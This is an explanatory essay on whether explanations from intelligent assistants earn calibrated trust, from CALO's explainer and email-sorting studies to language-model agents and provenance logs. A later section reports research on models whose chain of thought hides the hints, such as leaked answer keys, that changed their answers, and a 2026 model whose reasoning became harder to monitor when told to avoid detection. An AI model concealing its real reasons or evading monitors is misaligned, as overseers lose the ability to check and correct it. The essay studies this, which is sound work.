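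The rules came from a program called Ripper, which agreed with the employee's filing for 75% of the messages. The other two explanations came from a Naive Bayes classifier, which agreed for 60%. It gives each folder *k* a score by adding up the weights of the words in the message:

score(*k*) = Σⱼ *w*ⱼₖ *x*ⱼ

Here *x*ⱼ is 1 if word *j* appears in the message and 0 if it doesn't. The weight *w*ⱼₖ is the logarithm of the ratio between the share of messages in folder *k* that contain the word and the share of all other messages that do. Suppose "love" appears in 20% of personal messages and 5% of the rest. Its weight for Personal is ln 4, or about 1.4. If "trader" appears in 2% of personal messages and 8% of the rest, its weight is about −1.4, so the two weights add up to zero in a message that contains both words.

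Participants ranked the explanations as follows:

| Explanation | Ranked easiest to understand | Ranked favourite |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | 9 | 7 |
| Keywords | 3 | 3 |
| Similar message | 1 | 3 |

The researchers also tested participants' understanding by having them predict where the program would put a new message. Nearly everyone could do this after seeing rules or keywords, but only four of the 13 could after seeing similar messages. Some participants still liked the similar-message explanations because they began with "Wow!" and felt like conversation. A designer who asked only which explanation people liked could therefore choose one they didn't understand.

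No participant commented favourably on the list of words that counted against a folder. The list correctly showed which words lowered the folder's score, but participants couldn't see why a program would file a message in Personal while citing words that made Personal less likely. The words in favour of a folder could also be odd, as in one message where the top word for Personal was "ill", probably because the software had removed the apostrophe from "I'll".

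### When users corrected the sorter

Participants disagreed with the program on 28% of messages. They were right in most of these cases, judging by the employee's own filing, but were wrong on 6% of all messages. They also made 331 criticisms and suggestions about how the program reasoned. Of these, 53% were about using different words, and 12% were about giving words more or less weight. Others relied on knowledge the program lacked, such as the fact that a sender was Enron's chairman. Stumpf and colleagues estimated that existing methods could incorporate about half of the suggestions.

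A simplified explanation can mislead a user who is trying to correct the program. One participant objected that the program had relied on the single word "points". In fact it had used every word in the message, but the explanation displayed only the most heavily weighted words that the two messages shared. A correction aimed at "points" would have changed the model when the fault was in the explanation. Stumpf and colleagues note that software that accepts such corrections would need some way to distinguish faults in the model from faults in the explanation.

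The two later experiments reused the participants' suggestions about words. To make comparison possible, the researchers kept only the Personal and Enron News folders, trained the classifier on 50 messages and tested it on 371 new ones. The baseline classifier learned from the participants' corrected folders but not from their suggestions, while two other methods used both.

The *constraint* method required the classifier to drop any word that a participant rejected and to count any word they promoted towards their chosen folder. Using the suggestions that participants made after seeing keywords, this method reduced average accuracy from 64% to 59%. Some participants had suggested words that the classifier already relied on, such as "enron" for Enron News. In other cases, the requirements made the classifier's remaining weights worse.

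*User co-training* treated the participant's words as a second, very simple classifier. For each unsorted message, it counted how many of the participant's words for each folder appeared, and multiplied the count by the Naive Bayes classifier's confidence in that folder. It then took the ten messages whose top-scoring folder led by the most, added them to the training set and retrained. Average accuracy rose from 64% to 77%, and 11 of the 13 participants' classifiers improved. The largest gains came where the baseline had done worst. One classifier rose from 44% to 81%, but another fell from 65% to 51%.

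The 77% score is only slightly better than the 76% a program would have scored by putting every message in Personal, where 283 of the 371 test messages belonged. The experiment shows that advice can substantially improve a classifier that has learned badly from a few examples, but it is weaker evidence that the improved classifier was good at sorting email.

User co-training helped less with suggestions prompted by similar messages, improving seven of 12 classifiers and raising average accuracy only from 64% to 68%. Participants had understood this kind of explanation least, which may have made their suggestions less useful, but the study was too small to establish that.

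In those experiments, participants never saw what their advice did. *Integrating Rich User Feedback into Intelligent User Interfaces*, by Stumpf, Sullivan and colleagues, described a live test in January 2008. The researchers built an email program that showed the ten most important keywords for each folder prediction. Users could add or delete keywords or increase their weight, and the program then marked in red every email whose predicted folder had changed. The researchers recruited 43 students and had usable records for 30.

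Advice improved accuracy over the baseline for 18 of these 30 participants (60%). If advice were equally likely to help or harm, at least 18 would still improve about 18% of the time, so this isn't strong evidence of a benefit. The changes ranged from a 46% fall in accuracy to a 54% rise. Participants who took longer between filing emails tended to end up with more accurate classifiers.

The test was hard for the users because they were sorting strangers' email. They agreed with the original owners' filing only 64% of the time, while the baseline learned from the owners' correct folders. People sorting their own email would know what their folders were for, but they would still make mistakes, and an assistant that learned from every correction would learn those mistakes too.

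Later researchers kept trying to give users explanations they could act on. Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, in *Why-Oriented End-User Debugging of Naive Bayes Text Classification*, treated correcting a learned assistant as debugging by people who aren't programmers. *LIMEADE* (2020) extended the idea to opaque models, whose internal features a user could not read. It explains a prediction with a list of features that people can understand, which usually differ from the model's own, and lets the user give advice about them. It then generates artificial training examples that reflect the advice and retrains the original model on them.

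### GILA and explanations that improve learning

Meanwhile, McGuinness and her colleagues had begun working on explanation in GILA, the learning system to which they had hoped in 2007 to transfer ICEE's approach. *An ensemble architecture for learning complex problem-solving techniques from demonstration* (Zhang, Shrestha and colleagues, 2012), which McGuinness and Dietterich co-wrote, describes how GILA combined several learners. A central component gave the learners training examples and parts of a problem to solve, then selected and combined their proposed solutions.

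With this design, the central component did not need access to how each learner represented its knowledge, which made it easier to combine very different methods. But this also limited its explanations. The central component could report which learner had proposed a step and why it preferred that proposal to the others, but the learner would have to supply the reason for the proposal, as with CALO's vendor ranker.

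In *Towards the Explanation of Workflows* (2009), a paper associated with GILA, Michaelis, Ding and McGuinness worked on visual explanations of the logs that complex systems keep. They argue that encoding a log in a structured language such as OWL, on which PML is also based, does not by itself make the log understandable. Someone still has to decide what to show the user. A fair test of the 2007 prediction about reuse would measure how much of ICEE's schema and how many of its strategies GILA could use unchanged.

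Glass asked in her 2011 dissertation how explanations could improve an adaptive system's learning as well as the user's confidence in its results. In FindPhone, for example, several rules could fit the user's demonstration with Nigel Park: copy the first number in the entry, the number labelled "Office", or the number with the institute's area code. A second demonstration on an entry with the same layout would also fit all of these rules, so CALO would not learn which to prefer. If CALO instead showed the user that its rule was to copy the first number in each entry, the user could correct it in one sentence.

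The Oregon State participants were willing to make corrections of this kind, but their advice sometimes made the software worse. An assistant that learns from such corrections should therefore let the user see the effect of each one and reverse it. The live email program did this simply, with red markings and an undo button. Before adopting the corrected rule for FindPhone, CALO could rerun the last ten lookups under it and list any numbers that changed.

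## Whether explanations earn trust

The CALO team concluded from its interviews that explanations could address most of the concerns that kept people from trusting the assistant. This was a prediction, because the interviews recorded what users said they wanted and did not test the effect of providing it. In later experiments with shopping advisers, text classifiers and other systems, explanations often raised people's trust but were much less reliable at helping them notice when the system was wrong.

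### Eight themes and one remedy

Glass and colleagues judged that explanation fully addressed five of the eight themes in their interviews and partly addressed two.

Some of these matches were almost guaranteed. Two themes, the questions users wanted to ask and the level of detail they wanted, are about explanations themselves, and two more, transparency and provenance, are complaints about missing information, which explanations supply. The other four themes were the real test: usability, being ignored, mismatched expectations, and autonomy and verification. For each of these, users needed something besides an explanation, such as working software, an assistant that followed their preferences, an honest account of the assistant's limits at the start, or a chance to stop a purchase.

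Counting themes also gives them all the same weight. If bugs reduced trust in CALO more than all the other problems combined, explanation could address seven of the eight themes and still leave most users distrustful. Open-ended comments from 14 people can't show how much each problem reduced trust.

Users said that they distrusted CALO because they could not see its reasoning or sources. ICEE could show them both, so it should make them trust CALO more. But what users see may not reassure them. For example, someone who learns that CALO inferred a preference from two meetings has good reason to trust that preference less.

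### The comparison that the team planned

In 2008 Glass and colleagues planned to follow the interviews by comparing systems with and without explanations. The comparison would have tested their inference directly, since users of the same assistant would have differed only in whether they received explanations.

The abstracts of two later works, the August 2008 article by Glass and colleagues and Glass's 2011 thesis, do not mention a result from the comparison. An abstract can leave out an experiment, but this one would have tested the project's central claim, so the omission suggests that the team either never ran it or did not get a clear result.

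Holliday and Wilson ran a similar comparison on a different system in *User Trust in Intelligent Systems*. They measured users' trust repeatedly while the system either explained itself or did not. Trust rose at first and then returned to its starting level when the system gave explanations, and it fell when the system gave none.

This supports the CALO team's prediction, but the benefit was that users did not lose trust. A before-and-after survey of only the group with explanations would have missed it, and a survey taken halfway through would have shown a gain that did not last. Mohseni (2020) likewise found that explanations affected both how users' trust changed over time and its final level. A short trial could easily give the wrong impression of an assistant like CALO, which was meant to be used for months or years.

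### More trust, better understanding or better judgement

Neither pattern in Holliday and Wilson's study shows whether users were right to trust the system. The explanations prevented an unfair loss of trust if the system was reliable, but they may have kept users from learning that they should trust it less if it wasn't.

The CALO papers refer to several aims that need different tests. A questionnaire can measure whether users trust the assistant more. Glass and colleagues also wanted users to "understand these agents", which researchers can test by asking users to predict what the assistant will do. To test whether users' trust is calibrated, researchers must know which of the assistant's results are bad.

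Higher trust is different from better calibrated trust. Let *R* be the share of the assistant's correct results that users accept, and *W* the share of its wrong results that they accept. Higher trust raises *R*, *W* or both, while better calibration increases *R* − *W*.

Suppose an assistant places 100 laptop orders, of which 90 are right and ten are wrong. The figures in this table are invented:

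| Version | Right orders accepted (*R*) | Wrong orders accepted (*W*) | Gap | All orders accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 80% | 60% | 20 points | 78% |
| Reassuring explanation | 90% | 70% | 20 points | 88% |
| Revealing explanation | 80% | 20% | 60 points | 74% |

The reassuring explanation increases trust the most, although one more wrong order gets through. The revealing explanation lowers overall acceptance but stops four wrong orders. A study that measured only users' reported trust in the assistant would probably favour the reassuring version.

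Understanding how CALO works doesn't guarantee that users trust it the right amount, either. A user may know that CALO copies the first phone number in a directory entry and still not notice that the entry is out of date. Users' feeling that they understand CALO is even weaker evidence that their trust is well placed, since explanations can make people overestimate how well they understand a system.

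Researchers now separate these aims more often. Mohseni's framework for designing explainable systems recommends evaluation methods for different goals. A doctoral thesis by He (2025) focuses on "appropriate reliance", which is close to calibrated trust.

### Experiments that favour explanation

Some of the best early support for the CALO team's prediction came from research on online shopping. Wang and Benbasat (2007) studied recommendation agents, which ask shoppers what they need and suggest products. Their experiment compared explanations of how the agent reached its advice, why it asked its questions, and what trade-offs a shopper faced.

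"How" explanations strengthened people's belief in the agent's competence and benevolence, "why" explanations their belief in its benevolence, and trade-off explanations their belief in its integrity. These results fit well with the CALO interviews, in which users who could not see how CALO worked doubted its competence. But the results concern beliefs about the agent, so they are evidence only of higher trust. An agent that explained poor recommendations persuasively might have scored just as well.

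Lim, Dey and Avrahami (2009) measured understanding as well as trust in an experiment with more than 200 participants. Explanations of why a system behaved as it did improved people's understanding of it and strengthened their feelings of trust. Explanations of why it had not done something else were less helpful for understanding. The result is encouraging for ICEE, whose basic question was "Why are you doing this task?", but it does not show that users became better at catching mistakes.

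Later studies found that the effect of an explanation also depends on who receives it. In *Personalizing explanations of AI-driven hints to users' cognitive abilities*, Bahel, Sriram and Conati (2024) studied students using a tutoring program that explained its hints. They focused on students who scored low on conscientiousness or "need for cognition", the tendency to enjoy effortful thinking. Earlier findings had suggested that these students would benefit from the explanations but tended not to engage with them. Adapting the explanations to these students improved their understanding of the hints and their learning.

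This is evidence for better understanding, and it is also relevant to ICEE's menus. ICEE's user model covered people's preferences, but users who rarely choose a follow-up question may be the ones who most need its answer. In *Towards Balancing Preference and Performance through Adaptive Personalized Explainability*, Silva, Tambwekar and colleagues (2024) found that the explanations people preferred were not always the ones that helped them perform best. Their method, which considers both preference and performance, significantly improved performance.

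### Explanations for wrong answers

Testing whether explanations calibrate trust requires an assistant that is sometimes wrong and a way to score people's decisions. The study by Bansal and colleagues (2020), *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, met both requirements. Participants judged whether beer or book reviews were positive or negative, or answered questions from the LSAT, the American law school entrance test, and an AI recommended an answer each time.

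The researchers chose AI systems that were about as accurate as the participants. On the reviews, the AI was right 84% of the time, and people working alone in pilot tests scored 85% to 87%. On the LSAT questions, the AI scored 65% and people scored 67%. If an AI is much more accurate than people, they can improve their scores by accepting everything it recommends, so a persuasive explanation will look useful even if nobody has thought about it.

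About 100 people took part in each condition. One group worked alone, another saw the AI's recommendation and how confident it was, and the others also saw explanations. For reviews, an explanation highlighted the words that supported the AI's answer. For LSAT questions, it was a written argument of one or two sentences.

On the beer reviews, people scored 82% alone and 89% when shown the AI's recommendation and confidence. Adding an explanation of the recommended answer gave 88%, not a significant change. Explanations made no significant difference to overall accuracy on the other two tasks either.

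The overall scores hid two opposite effects. On the beer reviews and LSAT questions, explaining the recommended answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, so *R* and *W* both rose. But on the book reviews, explanations improved accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could spot the AI's mistakes on this task and so learned to rely on it less.

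Participants in the study's pilot had wanted better explanations, so for the reviews the researchers added explanations selected by a person. On the beer reviews, 53% of participants found these useful, compared with 38% for the AI's own explanations, but their decisions were not significantly more accurate. This result weakens the CALO team's inference, which also relied on users' accounts of what would help.

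However, unlike some of ICEE's explanations, the LSAT arguments did not report how the AI had reached its answer. One of the researchers condensed the arguments for correct answers from a test-preparation book, then wrote equally polished arguments for the wrong ones. When the AI made a mistake, participants saw a good case for the wrong answer. ICEE reported facts from an agent's records, and some of those facts could count against the result. For example, the date on vendor B's two-year-old page gives the user a reason to stop, whereas an argument for buying from vendor B encourages them to approve the order.

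To make explanations more candid, Bansal and colleagues tested a version that highlighted the evidence for the AI's second choice as well as its first when the AI's confidence was low. People then agreed less with its low-confidence recommendations, but their overall accuracy still didn't improve significantly. One likely reason is that a user who rightly rejects a recommended laptop, for example, still has to find a better one.

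The mere presence of an explanation may also raise trust. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, list this among the possible reasons why explanations had failed to reduce over-reliance, which they define as agreeing with an AI when it is wrong. For example, a user might trust an assistant more for saying "I chose this laptop because it suits your needs", which has the form of a reason but contains almost no information.

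Vasconcelos and colleagues describe an earlier experiment with "cognitive forcing functions", which make people think harder, for example by having them wait before they see the AI's explanation. These reduced over-reliance, but people also became less willing to accept correct advice. Participants performed best in the conditions they liked and trusted least.

### When checking is cheap

Vasconcelos and colleagues argued that many earlier experiments had used explanations that took almost as much effort to check as doing the task. They did not conclude that explanations are useless. A person checking an explanation of an answer about a passage, for example, has to read the passage, and could then answer the question without help. Under those conditions, accepting the AI's answer to save effort is often sensible.

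Five experiments with 731 participants tested this by having people look for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. In the first, showing an explanation rather than only the AI's answer made no difference to over-reliance in easy mazes but reduced it in harder ones. In the next two, explanations reduced over-reliance more when they took less effort to understand. In the fourth, a higher reward for correct answers also reduced over-reliance. The last measured how much money explanations were worth to people, who valued them more when they were easy to understand or the mazes were hard.

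The same reasoning applies to a user deciding whether to check CALO's calendar entries. In the earlier example, a five-minute check saved time only if more than one entry in four was wrong. If an explanation reduces the check to 30 seconds, the threshold falls to one in 40, and a user whose assistant makes mistakes 10% of the time would save time by checking. If the explanation takes five minutes to follow, checking still wouldn't save that user time.

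If ICEE gives the date of a quote, the user can quickly check it, but an answer such as "Getting quotes is one step in buying a laptop" gives the user nothing to check. The CALO team's claim is therefore more plausible for explanations of provenance than for explanations of the task hierarchy.

Mazes are unusually well suited to explanation, however, because anyone can check a proposed route by following it. Users could not check many of CALO's results this way. If a learned component ranks vendors by hundreds of weights, a short explanation may be easy to read but make the ranking no easier to verify. A quick check can also mislead a user if the record itself is false, such as when a price has the wrong date beside it. The maze experiments therefore show that explanations can improve calibration when a person has an easy and independent way to test them.

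### Agents whose plans look right

In the experiments with reviews and mazes, the AI gave advice. CALO also acted, and a person supervising an agent has to judge a series of steps, some of which may depend on earlier mistakes. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) studied this with an assistant built on the large language model GPT-3.5-turbo. The assistant wrote a numbered plan and then carried it out in a simulated environment, turning each main step into one action, such as booking a flight or making a payment.

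The experiment had 248 participants and four conditions. Some people could edit the plan before the assistant used it, while others had to accept it as written. Within each group, some could approve or change every action, and the rest watched the assistant carry out the plan automatically. Everyone worked on the same six tasks and reported whether they trusted the plan, and later the execution, to produce a correct outcome. The researchers paid a small bonus for each high-quality plan and each correct result.

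Three tasks began with a correct plan and three with a flawed one. The table shows how many of the 127 people who could not edit the plans trusted each one. These figures are calculated from the researchers' calibration scores. The last two columns show how often each task ended correctly for people with no control over the plan or its execution, and for people with control over both.

| Task | Initial plan | Trusted the plan | Correct result, no control | Correct result, full control |
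|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two currency trades | Flawed | 84% | 0% | 13% |
| Credit card payment | Flawed | 84% | 78% | 75% |
| Television repair | Flawed | 94% | 44% | 52% |
| Weekday alarm | Correct | 96% | 95% | 82% |
| Return flight | Correct | 85% | 98% | 90% |
| Trip to Japan | Correct | 81% | 6% | 22% |

On average, these participants trusted 87% of the flawed plans and 87% of the correct ones. *R* and *W* were therefore equal, so participants were no more likely to trust a correct plan than a flawed one.

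The currency task shows how a plausible plan misled people. The user wanted to buy 10,000 euros with dollars and to sell 5,000 dollars for euros. The plan mentioned both trades but put them in a single step. Since the assistant could perform only one action per step, it left one trade out. The tutorial had explained the one-action limit, but the plan still made sense as ordinary English, and most people trusted it. Even among those who could edit the plan, and could have fixed it just by splitting the step in two, no more than 13% ended with a correct result.

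Editing plans did not improve calibration on any task, and it made calibration significantly worse for the alarm. Of the 121 people who could edit plans, 104 changed at least one, and some of them damaged plans that had been correct. Letting users approve each action helped with the trip to Japan, where the assistant often chose an itinerary that did not match the request. But more than three-quarters of the trips still went wrong. Control over either stage also took more effort and left people less confident in that stage.

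People judged the currency trades more accurately after seeing the results. In the group with no control, 89% had trusted the plan, but only 52% trusted the execution. Many had evidently noticed a missing trade that they had overlooked in the plan, though half still accepted the wrong outcome. For an assistant with a real bank account, noticing the mistake after the trade would be useful only if the user could still reverse the first trade or add the second.

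The calibration score for plans also has a weakness. He and colleagues asked people whether a plan could produce a correct outcome, but scored their answers against an expert rating of the plan itself. Trusting the credit card plan counted as an error because the plan was flawed, although the assistant completed the task correctly 78% of the time without help. Trusting the Japan plan counted as good judgement because the plan was correct, although it nearly always led to the wrong trip. Participants' trust would still look poorly calibrated if it were compared with outcomes, since they trusted the plan that never worked almost exactly as often as the flight plan that worked 98% of the time.

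The experiment also doesn't measure the effect of an explanation, because everyone saw a plan, which is closest to ICEE's answer to "What will you do next?" The three flawed plans were for the three tasks that people in a pilot test had rated riskiest, so it is hard to separate the effects of risk and plan quality. GPT-3.5-turbo is also a weak model by 2026 standards. A stronger one would make fewer mistakes on these tasks, but the remaining mistakes might be harder to see.

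Still, the result is a warning for the CALO team's approach. CALO's users wanted to see what the assistant was doing, and the people in this experiment could read every step in advance. They could also say why they trusted what they read; one wrote that the plans "look nice". He et al. connect their results with research on fact-checking, in which convincing explanations from language models led people to rely on wrong answers.

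One suggestion is to show the action the assistant expects to take beside each step of its plan. In the currency task, the user would see one trade listed next to a step meant to include two, and could fix the plan without remembering the rule about steps. This check would be easy to make, like those that worked in the mazes. It would have helped less with the trip to Japan, where the plan was correct but the assistant later chose the wrong itinerary.

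## What the findings mean for language-model agents

The assistant in He and colleagues' experiment ran on a large language model, as most general-purpose agents now do. Users can ask these agents anything that CALO's users wanted to know, in ordinary English instead of through a menu. But ICEE took its answers from the goals, conditions and procedures that SPARK used to choose its next step. A language model has no such records, so its answers can sound as good as ICEE's while being less closely tied to what the agent did.

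### Where the agent's reasons are

A language-model agent consists of a model and an ordinary program around it. Suppose a user asks one to buy a laptop:

1. The program sends the model a prompt with the user's request, some general instructions and a list of *tools*, which are actions the program can carry out, such as opening a web page or sending an email.
2. The model returns text, which may include written reasoning and a request to use a tool, such as opening vendor A's page.
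3. The program uses the tool and adds the result to the prompt.
4. The cycle repeats until the model returns a final answer instead of a tool request.

SPARK also ran in a loop, but it chose procedures by checking explicit conditions. A language model calculates its output using billions of numerical weights. The prompt may include the instruction "get three quotes", but the model has no stored condition that ends the task when the third quote arrives. If the agent stops after two, an explainer can't find an unmet condition to report.

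The user can still ask the agent why it stopped, and the model will answer based on the conversation so far. The answer may be correct, but the model writes it afterward, and nothing guarantees that it matches the calculation that made the agent stop.

Developers can restore some of the missing structure. If ordinary code counts the quotes and blocks the approval form until there are three, that code can report a missing quote as reliably as ICEE could. Chari and colleagues recommend designing explanation facilities early and in detail, so that the rest of the system can support them. They credit the idea to McGuinness's work on cognitive assistants. For a language-model agent, this largely means deciding which rules to put in code and which to leave in the prompt. Rules in code are easier to explain, but they make it harder for the agent to handle a purchase that its developers did not foresee.

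### The four questions and the log

The program around the model can also log each tool call's request, time and result. The table uses invented entries to show how far someone could use such a log to answer the four questions CALO's users thought of most often.

| Question | What the log can answer | What only the model's account can answer | What neither can answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| What are you doing now? | The agent asked vendor C for a price at 13:50 and has had no reply | The request is for the last of three quotes | Whether the agent will still aim for three quotes at its next step |
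| Why did you do that? | What the agent had read before it contacted vendor C | It contacted vendor C because the regular supplier was too expensive | Whether the supplier's price really led to that choice |
| When will you finish? | How long each completed step took | It still has to get approval and send the order | When vendor C will reply |
| What sources did you use? | Vendor A's email and vendor B's web page, and when the agent opened them | It relied on vendor B's page for the size of the memory | Where the model learned a fact that it picked up in training |

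The log is most useful for the question about sources, and it doesn't depend on what the model writes. If the model claims to have checked vendor B's current price but the log contains no visit to vendor B that day, the user knows the claim is false.

The log is least useful for answering "Why did you do that?" A developer can use it to rule out some reasons. For example, the agent can't have rejected the regular supplier over a price it had not yet seen. But an agent that has read ten pages could have acted on any of them. Debrief, which explained a simulated fighter pilot's decisions, addressed this problem by removing features of the situation and rerunning the decision. A developer could likewise delete one page from the prompt and see whether the agent still contacts vendor C. Because a language model's output can vary between identical runs, the developer would need to rerun the agent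 several times for each page.

### Whether written reasoning reports the real reasons

Many models write out intermediate steps, known as a *chain of thought*, before they answer. If these steps were faithful, they would solve much of the problem.

Researchers can't easily observe how a model reached its answer, so they often plant something that should influence the answer and check whether the chain of thought mentions it. In Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues did this by adding hints to multiple-choice questions. According to the summary in Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), when a hint had changed the answer, the chain of thought mentioned it 25% of the time for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% of the time for DeepSeek-R1. Unfaithful reasoning also tended to be longer, so a detailed explanation isn't a sign of an accurate one.

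Young ran a larger version of this test on 12 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint, then again with each of six hints pointing to a wrong answer. Young counted a hint as influential if the model changed its answer to the one in the hint. The faithfulness rate is the share of these cases in which the reasoning acknowledged the hint:

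faithfulness rate = influential hints acknowledged ÷ all influential hints

The five hints that added text to the question influenced 10,276 answers. Young measured acknowledgement in two ways. In the first, another model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint. In the second, Young searched for phrases such as "professor believes", counted any match as an acknowledgement, and sent the remaining cases to a panel of three models.

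| What the hint told the model | Influenced answers | Acknowledged, single judge | Acknowledged, phrase search and panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| It had chosen this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Tags attached to the question give this as the answer | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
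| Unauthorised access to the answer key revealed this answer | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |
| All five | 10,276 | 69.7% | 82.6% |

The two methods differ by more than 40 percentage points on the professor hint. One likely reason is that a model can mention the professor and then give an argument that appears not to rely on the professor's opinion. The phrase search would count this as an acknowledgement, but a judge deciding whether the answer depended on the hint might not.

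Young's faithfulness rate for DeepSeek-R1 was 74.8%, nearly twice the earlier figure. As possible reasons, Young suggests that the new hints were more explicit, that the model may have changed, and that the judge used a broader definition of acknowledgement. The rates could also be slightly too low, because a model may change its answer for a reason other than the hint. If it switched at random, it would choose the hinted answer one time in three, and Young's test would then count its reasoning as unfaithful for omitting a hint that had no effect.

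Even so, the single judge found no acknowledgement in about 3,100 cases, and chance is unlikely to explain most of them. Rates for individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, and model size explained very little of the difference. Developers who want to use a model's reasoning as an explanation would therefore have to test that model.

An agent shopping for a laptop might find an expert's endorsement on vendor B's page, which is similar to a planted hint. Suppose the agent recommends vendor B's laptop because of the endorsement. If the professor hint is a fair guide, the agent might mention only price and memory in its reasoning in nearly half of such cases. The user would then have no reason to ask whether vendor B had paid the expert.

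Users who see only the final answer would learn even less. In a rougher keyword count, Young found that models mentioned influential hints about 87.5% of the time in their reasoning and about 28.6% of the time in their final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, the figures were 93% and zero. Young suggests that the models suppress the acknowledgement. A simpler explanation may be that they had little reason to discuss hints in the final text because they were prompted to select exactly one answer. Under either explanation, users would need to see the reasoning to find out about the hint.

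*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) reports unfaithful reasoning even on standard benchmarks without planted hints. One sign is a model giving the same answer to two opposite questions and supporting each answer with different reasoning. For example, a model might answer "yes" when asked if laptop A is heavier than laptop B, citing the batteries, and "yes" again when asked if B is heavier than A, citing the screens. Models that reason at length before answering were generally more faithful in these tests, but not entirely.

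Baker and colleagues, whom Young cites, argue that chains of thought can be informative even when they are not fully faithful. This seems right. If the agent's reasoning mentions the endorsement, the user has learned something worth checking, though the lack of a mention doesn't show that the endorsement made no difference.

### Reasoning in newer models

Recent evidence suggests that this problem does not shrink as models improve. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September 2026, has lower *monitorability* than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning roughly that an observer can learn less about the model's behaviour from its reasoning. Astra has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes Astra's model card,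 in which OpenAI calls the decrease "substantial".

These findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to avoid detection. They don't show that Astra gives misleading reasons for ordinary purchases. OpenAI also found Astra less likely than Sol to violate safety and security restrictions. A user might therefore have a more dependable assistant whose remaining mistakes are harder to explain from its reasoning. OpenAI concludes that developers need ways to audit models besides reading their chains of thought.

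Future models may not produce readable reasoning. Astra uses *looped Transformers*, which pass information through the same layers several times. Several safety experts told Fortune (2026) that they worried less about Astra's own reasoning than about other companies copying the technique and extending it until people could no longer read a model's reasoning steps. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the company behind Astra to lead work on an industry standard for keeping reasoning monitorable. Without readable reasoning, an explainer would have to rely on the log and on whatever the model wrote when asked.

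### From PML to records of agents' actions

The log needs a format, especially when several agents and tools contribute to one result. CALO's team had used PML to connect its components. In April 2013 the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), the web standards body, published a more general set of specifications called PROV. Groth and Moreau (2013) explain in *PROV-Overview* that it records the "entities, activities, and people" involved in producing something. In the laptop purchase, vendor A's quote would be an entity, requesting it would be an activity, and the assistant would be the agent responsible for that request.

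Two of PML's designers contributed to this work. Pinheiro da Silva co-edited a 2010 report on what a provenance standard should support, and McGuinness co-edited PROV-O, the version of PROV written in the web language OWL. The 2010 report's eight recommendations included recording versions and representing procedures. An assistant would need both to explain how a learned procedure such as FindPhone had changed.

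PML was hard to reconcile with the general provenance models. In October 2010 a colleague proposed a mapping between PML and the Open Provenance Model, a forerunner of PROV. Pinheiro da Silva objected that almost none of the matches held once people compared the official definitions and tried to encode real cases. McGuinness (2012) told the PROV working group that PROV did not provide everything needed for a complete proof, but could record critical information to support one.

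*Provenance Markup Language (PML 3.0)*, by Lebo, McCusker and colleagues, adds some of what was missing by extending PROV-O with parts of the earlier PML. Alyssa Glass co-wrote its section on proofs. Its term *antecedent* is particularly relevant to language models. In PROV, an activity can *use* an entity. An antecedent is more specifically an entity used in such a way that the result derives from it. If an agent opens two vendors' pages but takes its price from only one, it has used both pages, but only that one is an antecedent of the price. A program with explicit rules can often record this difference, but when a language model chooses between two laptops, a log can usually show only which pages were in its prompt.

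Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues (2025) applied PROV to agents of this kind in *PROV-AGENT*. Their system records each prompt and response, the model's name and settings, and each use of a tool, then links them to the rest of the work. Like ICEE, it collects information through a wrapper and translates it into a general schema. The wrapper surrounds the calls to the language model, so it can capture everything the model receives and returns but not the calculation in between.

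The example is a metal 3D printer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee. A physics model predicts the effects of different settings for the next layer, another program scores them, and GPT-4o chooses one. Each choice influences the next, so one mistake can affect the rest of the part. The record lets an engineer trace a bad choice back to the sensor data and forward to every later layer it influenced. An office assistant could use the same forward search, so a user who found that vendor B's page was two years old could ask which other orders had relied on it.

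Souza and colleagues also include a query for the "reasoning behind the decision", which retrieves the scores, the physics model's output and GPT-4o's recorded response. This record preserves what GPT-4o wrote but can't establish that the response faithfully describes how it reached the decision. In a preliminary evaluation, they demonstrated the queries on a workflow that imitated the printer's, because the live connection was still under development. They did not test whether engineers found mistakes faster.

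### What an agent remembers

Some assistants keep notes about their users between conversations and, like CALO, need to explain what they have learned. Suppose a user writes "use vendor A this time", and the assistant saves the note "prefers vendor A". Months later, it skips two cheaper vendors. If the user can see only the note, they may realise it is wrong but not where it came from. If they can also see the original sentence and its date, they can tell that the assistant turned a one-time instruction into a general preference.

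A note that an assistant saves about a user is easier to inspect than the weights of an email sorter, because the user can read the note and correct or delete it. The user also needs to know when the assistant consults it. A log can show that the program added "prefers vendor A" to the prompt before a purchase, but not that the note caused the choice, which could also have come from a pattern the model learned in training. To test this, a developer could rerun the choice without the note.

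### What developers disclose

Users benefit from an agent's logs and reasoning only if the product shows them. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues) documented 30 widely used agents as of the end of 2025. Ten gave users detailed traces of the agent's actions along with its reasoning, and six showed a summary of the reasoning without detailed tool traces. The modern agents most like CALO are those that companies use to automate office work. For many of these, public information did not make clear whether anyone could monitor individual runs.

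Nearly all the agents relied on models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. A company that builds an agent on another company's model can record the request and the result, but it can't explain the model's choice unless the model's developer provides more information. SPARK had the same limitation when it called a learned vendor ranker.

Developers disclosed less about safety. Staufer and colleagues looked for eight kinds of information about each agent, including its safeguards, test results and known incidents, and found nothing for 135 of the 240 entries. The share of missing entries was highest for office-automation agents, at 66%, and lowest for chat assistants, at 44%. The researchers did not test the products, so these figures describe only what developers publish. A company may have good safeguards that it keeps private, and several products have probably changed since 2025.

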